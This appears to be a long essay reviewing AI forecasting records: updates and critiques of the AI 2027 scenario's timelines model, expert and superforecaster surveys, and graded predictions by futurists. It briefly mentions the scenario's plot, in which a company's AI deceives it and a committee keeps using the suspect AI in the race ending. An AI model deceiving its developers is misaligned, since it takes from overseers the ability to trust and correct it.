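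The next update, in November, moved in the opposite direction. METR had just examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

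They now expected that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. But outsiders can't check the main evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

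The forecasters' expected dates moved later over 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the point where a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was still January 2030, yet by November he expected the harder milestone, the automated researcher, to come in 2027. His August range allowed for such a change, with a 10% chance of June 2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

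### Ten steps at 80%

The standard objection to scenarios is that detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Every further step lowers that chance, and *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps.

Readers tend to find a scenario more probable as details are added, because each detail helps them imagine how the rest could happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this on 115 professionals at a forecasting congress. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend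 relations that year. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more probable, but the second group gave it more than three times the probability.

Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario represents many similar paths. If China steals a different model, or steals the same one six months later, the story may still end the same way. Suppose half of all failed steps still lead to much the same situation. Each step then has a 90% chance of keeping the story on course, and the chance of reaching the ending rises from 11% to 35%.

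The reply works only if someone can say which details don't matter. China's national AI project is a useful test because the story had it under way by mid-2026. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the suspect AI because it fears a Chinese rival, and without a strong one it might have stopped. But the leading American companies turned out to be much closer together than in the story, and a company with a lead of a few weeks may be just as unwilling to stop. Events may therefore match the story again at this point with a different rival, and a plan that dealt only with China would not cover that case.

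Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give people false comfort. Someone who doubts the ending may hedge at every step, saying 80% when the evidence supports 95%. Over ten steps, that lowers the combined chance from about 60% to 11%. Yudkowsky has long complained that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People are especially prone to forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. If AIs have already taken over most AI research, for instance, the next generation is much more likely to arrive quickly.

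In research described in his 2005 book, Tetlock tested how writing scenarios affects experts' judgement. He had specialists imagine in detail how several different futures for Canada or Japan could come about, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Each scenario had made its outcome seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others enough. The foxes, who had made better forecasts in the rest of his research, were more prone to this error than the hedgehogs. They were good at seeing how events might turn out differently, and the exercise led them to believe in too many possibilities.

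Imagining alternative outcomes helps people who have stopped considering them, but harms those who already consider many. When Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to imagine ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in war, the experts became less sure that its peaceful end had been inevitable.

When the experts' probabilities add up to more than 100%, the error is easy to correct once someone notices it. A person who gives 60%, 50% and 40% to three outcomes, only one of which can happen, can divide each by 1.5 to get 40%, 33% and 27%. But this assumes that every outcome has had its own story. AIs become superhuman within a few years in both endings of *AI 2027*, which gives no equally vivid account of progress stalling in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, which is the right remedy. One response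 was "Slopworld", a scenario about the dangers of mediocre AI by a physicist who writes under the name titotal.

### titotal's critique of the dates

In June 2025 titotal also published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates, arguing that neither strong theory nor much data supported the model and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it.

Much of the dispute concerns one assumption. In part of the model, every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, then the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

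*t* + *td* + *td*² + … = *t* / (1 − *d*)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, this comes to 45 months. On this curve, AIs can do tasks of any length after less than four years, even without counting any help from AIs in research. If each doubling took only 5% less time, the wait would be 90 months, and if the doublings didn't get any faster, AIs would never reach that point. Past measurements can't show which of these rates is right, because titotal could fit many different curves to them that lead to very different futures.

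titotal also noticed that the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work today would reach infinity on the same date as one that could manage 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project answered that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AIs are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That removes the absurdity: on the same 10% rule, the AI with 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years. But it doesn't show that 10% is the right figure.

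Its main argument for accelerating growth is conceptual. An AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but the date depends on whether it bends at tasks of a week or of ten years, which the argument doesn't settle. One reader, who describes trying the simulation code in *The practical value of flawed models*, simply set the chance of such growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

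The critique also led to the discovery of a plain mistake. In the model, AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once AIs could do all coding. Halfway between the two, the code gave a factor of 3.06, but Lifland had meant it to give 1.87. When extended to earlier years, the faulty code implied that AI had slowed research down. Correcting this mistake alone moved the median date for an AI that outdoes the best programmers nine months later.

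The *Response to titotal's critique* reports the combined effect of the corrections and improvements prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the simpler of the model's two versions moved its median date for such an AI from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 but still rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad.

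They argued that everyone has to rely on some view about when AGI will come. A person deciding whether to go to law school pays most of the cost at once and collects the benefit over decades, so it matters whether AGI might arrive before graduation. Refusing to estimate the chance usually means treating it as zero. They thought an imperfect model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone, and compared their work to the US military's wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would match them exactly.

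titotal preferred plans that hold up however AI turns out. The forecasters agreed, but pointed out that this advice is hard to follow without some idea of the odds. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to the AI companies' own short estimates, and these call for very different plans.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. For someone asking whether to take short timelines seriously, 55% and 30% lead to much the same answer. But the original model was of little use to anyone who wanted to know the year, even if it was the best available, because fixing it moved the median by more than two years. The arrival of automated researchers in 2027 would not show that the original calculation was sound, because the faulty code would have been right by luck.

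### Gaps, assumptions and early signs

The dispute did uncover something that a bare forecast of "AGI by 2027" would have hidden. To get from test results to a date, the forecasters had to say how long a time horizon an AI would need before it could take over a company's coding. By August 2026 they had concluded that this was unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. This is a gap in the argument from METR's graph to automated research, and it affects anyone who relies on that graph, including people who have never read *AI 2027*. The forecasters partly filled it with two other measures, company revenue and the amount by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and all three gave similar dates. (They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views.)

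A story can also reveal assumptions that are easy to overlook. Kokotajlo and colleagues simply assume that OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. But a company that finds its newest AI deceiving it needs time to build a safer one. With a lead of less than two months, it would soon fall behind unless its rivals agreed to wait or a government made them. The slowdown ending is therefore reassuring only if the company could plausibly get that time.

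Writing the story also helped its writers identify what to watch. AI-driven acceleration of research was so important to the plot that they had given it a value for each period, so when METR's estimate arrived, they could see within days that it was ahead of schedule. Someone who only vaguely expected AI to improve itself someday would have had nothing to compare the estimate with.

None of this shows how likely the race ending is. The two endings share everything up to the committee's decision in the autumn of 2027, so even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would be equally likely under either one, a likelihood ratio of 1. The grading is therefore evidence about how soon the decision might come, but not about what the committee would choose. One reader of the February grading similarly complained that benchmarks and revenue have numbers to check, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI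 is aligned, and the difference between the endings depends on that. Getting a probability for either ending requires estimating the chance of each step and each choice separately, as formal models of the arguments for extinction do, and the story includes none of those estimates.

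## How surveys and panels of forecasters did on AI

Anyone who needs a probability for one step of a scenario can ask a group of forecasters, so the track record of such groups on AI matters. Researchers have collected dated forecasts from several groups since 2016, and many of those forecasts had come due by late 2026.

### Volunteers forecasting 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 volunteers forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey run by the website AI Digest. Most had heard of the survey on X or through the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though few had more than five years of it. As a group they expected fast progress, and three-quarters gave a chance above 10% that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something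 extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' level) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
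| Cybench, problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(The later scores are the best ones known after OpenAI's model o3 appeared.)

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and the other three missed, some too high and some too low. A few dozen respondents explained their answers, which gives some idea of what went wrong with Cybench. Some just said the test looked hard, without extending the trend in past scores. Others thought AI companies would keep quiet about high scores, since a model good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their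 models for this test and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the scores didn't end up closer to 90%.

They did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have given a forecast of about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure explains around 40% of the miss, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year rather than 3.4-fold.

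The respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that its autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. On the weapons question, many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help an expert invent a new kind of threat. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the rating rose for this reason.

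### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Some of the volunteers were experienced forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, but anyone could join. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, chose people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament based on their forecasting records or expertise. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded others. Most of the 172 questions concerned the distant future, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

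Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
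| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real figure is much lower because a single surprise about the speed of AI would push up all four.

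Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on other topics, such as green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

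Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. People can build an excellent record on such questions by expecting little to happen. Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where this habit often works, but it seems to have misled them about AI.

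### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. Where experts and the public differ, the public usually expects less progress.

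Most LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040, but some short-term ones can already be judged. In October, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is on the panel, reviewed several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The institute has reported on others.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% (most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
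| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

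AI had nearly reached the panel's time-horizon forecast before the survey closed. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly below what the panel expected by December.

The percentages make the programming result look more dramatic than it is. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, a score the median expert had not expected until 2030. But a reader pointed out in the comments that the test set held only 15 problems. When the experts were asked, the best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts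 to two. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the best score at the end of 2025. His own forecast for a year later was 23%, well above the panel's average.

Judging these forecasts before their deadline also introduces a bias. When a number mostly goes up, a forecast of it can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. A review written in October will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too low. Todd thinks his own forecast that the leading companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Still, FrontierMath scores had passed the level most panellists expected for the end of 2026 a full year early, and the question about work tasks had already reached its deadline.

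Some LEAP questions will be hard to judge at any date. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030, and first reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But it had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. An expert could answer 23% whether certain of that share or only guessing, and either way the answer is not a probability that the scenario will happen. Both titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, and a reader of the launch post pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report.

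### Who was furthest behind

Todd ranks groups of forecasters on about 18 months of AI progress. In his view, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, while experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

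This seems to conflict with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents forecast benchmark scores so well. Both groups' forecasts for FrontierMath help explain the difference. Around the end of 2024, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% by December 2025. In August 2025, Todd told LEAP that he expected 32% by December 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Most panellists therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the median AI Digest respondent had expected for the end of 2025, even though the panellists had eight more months of news.

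Most of the difference therefore comes from who took part. LEAP's organisers chose panellists for their standing in a field or their forecasting record. The AI Digest respondents volunteered, and Epoch AI suspects they were more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. That outlook happened to be right for 2025. The questions also differed, since AI Digest's benchmark questions looked only a year ahead and came with recent scores to extrapolate from. On revenue and weapons, where the respondents had less to go on, their forecasts were too slow as well.

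The period matters just as much. The best FrontierMath score rose to about 41% during 2025 and then to 94% in the first nine months of 2026. A group that forecast 2025 exactly right could easily have predicted far too little progress for 2026. The AI Digest result is good evidence that an enthusiastic and fairly well-informed crowd can forecast benchmarks a year ahead when progress continues at roughly the pace it expects, but it comes from only one year.

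Todd reports similar mistakes in his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the companies' hype. Looking back, he judged about three of its informal predictions for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too slow. Of the formal forecasts he later made for LEAP, he counts three within the range he had given and two that were far too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he hadn't known whether this would last. He therefore often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

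He also says he misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects another gain of two percentage points from 10% will predict 12% instead of 20%. The doubling can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it makes a big difference at low scores. Todd thinks that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

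Two parts of his ranking are less secure than the rest. Superforecasters and experts differed widely in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP they mostly agree, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters if anything expected faster progress. They forecast a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, against the experts' 3.4, and expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did. LEAP also asks panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39, about twice as much as the experts'.

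The company leaders' place in the ranking is also uncertain, but because they seldom answer the same questions as everyone else. In December 2024, for instance, Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He gave no probability to score, and people could argue indefinitely about whether the prediction came true. Todd's verdict on the leaders is an informed impression, without the recorded numbers that support his verdict on the panel.

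### AI researchers and the Millennium Problems

In 2016, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing an essay for a high-school history class. About seven years later, Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was astonished at how accurate they were. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. They expected the history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that AI managed it that year.

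Then he looked at the 2022 survey, in which Grace put the same questions to about 740 researchers. By the time he graded these answers, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the median researcher had predicted. Three had been reached before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

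Alexander graded the second survey before any of its median dates had passed, so no milestone could have counted as late. "Nine early and none late" is therefore weaker evidence against the survey than it sounds. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine came when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of having happened yet. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

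The two groups came from the same profession and answered the same questions, but only the first group's forecasts looked good. Alexander suspects that many researchers said any task that sounded difficult but possible was five or ten years away, whatever year it was, rather than predicting a date. In 2016 such answers put many milestones in the early 2020s, which turned out to be right. In 2022 similar answers pointed to the late 2020s, although AI had already reached those milestones or was about to. The typical median date moved three years later between the surveys, about halfway between what he would expect if researchers were predicting dates and if they were repeating intervals. Small changes in wording also had large effects. The 2016 researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, they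 said 2138.

A further survey in December 2024 reached over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The researchers' date was about thirty years away, the same gap as in Platt's Law, an old joke Alexander mentions, which holds that forecasts always put transformative AI thirty years in the future.

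LEAP's experts expected AI to solve a Millennium Problem sooner. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that the median of 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over the period. Todd, who had been too cautious about FrontierMath, was more cautious here too and gave 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%.

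On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers by the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

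Few people predicted this. Among the few, Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

How badly the forecasters did depends on the forecast. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so the summer forecast alone doesn't show that its makers were badly calibrated. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026 either, though it suggests that most researchers thought success so soon was very unlikely. LEAP's answers are more informative because they varied so much. The most optimistic quarter of its experts gave success by 2040 at least an 81% chance, and the most pessimistic quarter gave it 30% or less. If each group assumed a constant yearly chance of success until it happened, an optimist at 81% would have thought success within about a year more than four times as probable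 as a pessimist at 30% would. The proofs are therefore a good reason to give more weight to the optimists.

Different wording could still have changed the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for the prize only two years after a journal publishes it, so a forecaster who bet against AI winning a Millennium Prize in 2026 was right. Alpöge says he supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof during six weeks of work with Claude, so the proof clearly meets LEAP's condition of substantial help but might not meet a requirement that AI do it alone.

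### Whether AI is harder to forecast

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail on it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) supports the claim that they work well elsewhere. It reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, events generally happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, though some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias. Metaculus's record also suggests that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects. An analysis that Alexander cites compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on average but by only 0.88 on the 56 AI questions, though those questions may just have been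 more difficult.

Alexander writes that AIs now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, yet they too have underestimated AI every year. The underestimates are therefore unlikely to be due entirely to some peculiarity of the people on these panels.

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a problem. Their view is reasonable, because errors about AI are correlated and one surprise may account for many misses. But the misses in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP came from different years and were mostly in the same direction. By August 2025, LEAP's panellists could see that AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad years ahead of most forecasts, yet most of them still underestimated how well it would do on FrontierMath.

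### Where forecasts were right or too fast

Most of the same forecasters, Todd included, expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. They deserve only modest credit, because nearly everyone expected the same.

Forecasters could be right about the economy while being so wrong about the companies' revenue because even $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year. AI companies could therefore grow far faster than anyone expected without much effect on the national figures. Similarly, LEAP's panellists underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI by a large fraction, but the true figure was still under 6%.

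The AI Digest respondents overestimated how quickly public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, but it barely moved. Some had predicted more than 5% because they thought AI would start taking jobs and people would worry more about its safety. Epoch AI's analyst thought the mistake fitted economists' common complaint that people who work on a technology overestimate how much it matters to everybody else.

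The forecasts that would test this more thoroughly cannot be scored yet. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unlike most of the benchmark questions, these two forecasts are far enough apart that the result should clearly favour one of them.

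## How named forecasters and published models did

Panels like LEAP answer a fixed list of questions, so nobody has to decide afterwards which of their forecasts to count. Most people famous for their predictions have never joined such a panel. To judge them, someone has to search their books, blogs and talks for statements that look like predictions and decide what each one meant. These decisions can affect the verdict as much as the forecaster's skill does.

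### Futurists on Wikipedia's list

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded futurists' past predictions to learn which ways of predicting the future had worked. To avoid hand-picking people, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were clear enough and old enough to grade. He took each prediction as written, so an event that came late counted as a miss. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whether or not it happens.

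Luu scored the business author Patrick Dixon at 10% accuracy, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Several others had made few predictions that Luu could grade, and he found none of those correct.

Kurzweil's score is surprising because his admirers often credit him with 86%. That figure comes from an article that counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. Luu went through the list the article cited and found 59 predictions he could grade, of which four had come true. The two counts may not cover the same predictions, but if the 59 were among the 147, Kurzweil would have scored only 63% even if the other 88 had all come true.

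A forecaster's score depends a lot on how graders treat predictions that were half right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". He relied partly on volunteers' ratings of 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Stuart Armstrong, who reported the results, pooled all the ratings, and 12% of them were "true". Karnofsky read this as the share of predictions that had come true, and he also gave credit for "weakly true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Another 32 predictions were clearly false, and the other 70 fell in between.

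Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up, but averaging also introduces bias. If four volunteers rate a prediction 1 ("true") and a fifth rates it 4, the average is 1.6, which no longer rounds to 1.

A forecaster's success rate also means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Luu thinks this shows good judgement, but he points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Kurzweil's bold predictions failed, and his few correct ones were similarly safe, such as his prediction that no economic collapse would end growth.

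Luu thinks the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. He started from an inflated number (the rise in the United States was about 0.2 years a year) and assumed it would accelerate.

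The better forecasters knew their subjects well and studied their own mistakes. Luu's examples are the programmer Steve Yegge and the Microsoft executives who wrote memos about the internet in the 1990s. Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 on strict grading, and would have got 7 or 8 with credit for being roughly right. But Luu chose these people from memory, already knowing they had done well, after finding nobody accurate on Wikipedia's list. He also mentions Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who was just as well informed but said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant market share. The review is therefore better evidence about which methods fail than about which ones work.

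### A sceptic's predictions

Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) reviewed predictions by Zitron, the AI sceptic Luu had seen cited most. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow either, and that this was why such companies were forcing AI into everything. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini AI was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have been fired. Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline.

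Luu first saw a list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster, and he suspected the list was biased. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, right or wrong, and read the posts it linked to. The Reddit list included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

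Luu didn't count this as a success either, since a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. He had good reason to leave such predictions out, because they can hide a serious error. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 for that prediction. Adding 99 predictions that could hardly fail brings the average below 0.01, which is an excellent score even though the forecaster was wrong about the only thing in doubt.

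Luu concludes that Zitron has been wrong about nearly everything that has resolved. Luu clearly has a low opinion of Zitron and admits that he gets careless when reading a lot of bad reasoning. After publication, he corrected an entry because he had misread which OpenAI model Zitron meant. The revenue figures don't depend on Luu's opinion, but his claim that Zitron is extremely overconfident is harder to check, because Luu had to translate phrases like "should have been fired" into probabilities himself.

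Zitron later wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after that, which makes his track record harder to extend.

### What to do with partial hits

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them all in the next edition. They count 33 of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 23 as misses and 13 as partial hits, which got the direction right but missed some specific condition. The writers are grading their own predictions, but they give a reason for every verdict and don't change the original wording.

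Even with a complete list, the score depends heavily on the partial hits:

| Treatment of partial hits | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave them out | 59% | 40% |
| Count them as hits | 67% | 70% |

The writers say that most of the events they predict are unlikely, such as a particular takeover falling through. If so, being right half the time is impressive. But they don't give probabilities, so readers can't tell how often the writers expected to be right.

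Many of the misses came true later. In 2023 the writers predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, and then it happened. Other misses did not come true, such as the prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. The writers did better on what AI companies would build and sell (75% with half credit) than on investment or geopolitics (38% each), though they made only four predictions in each of the last two categories.

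### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued against the extra weight that people who worry about AI often give Yudkowsky's opinion because he has thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone. Garfinkel listed predictions of Yudkowsky's that had turned out badly. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

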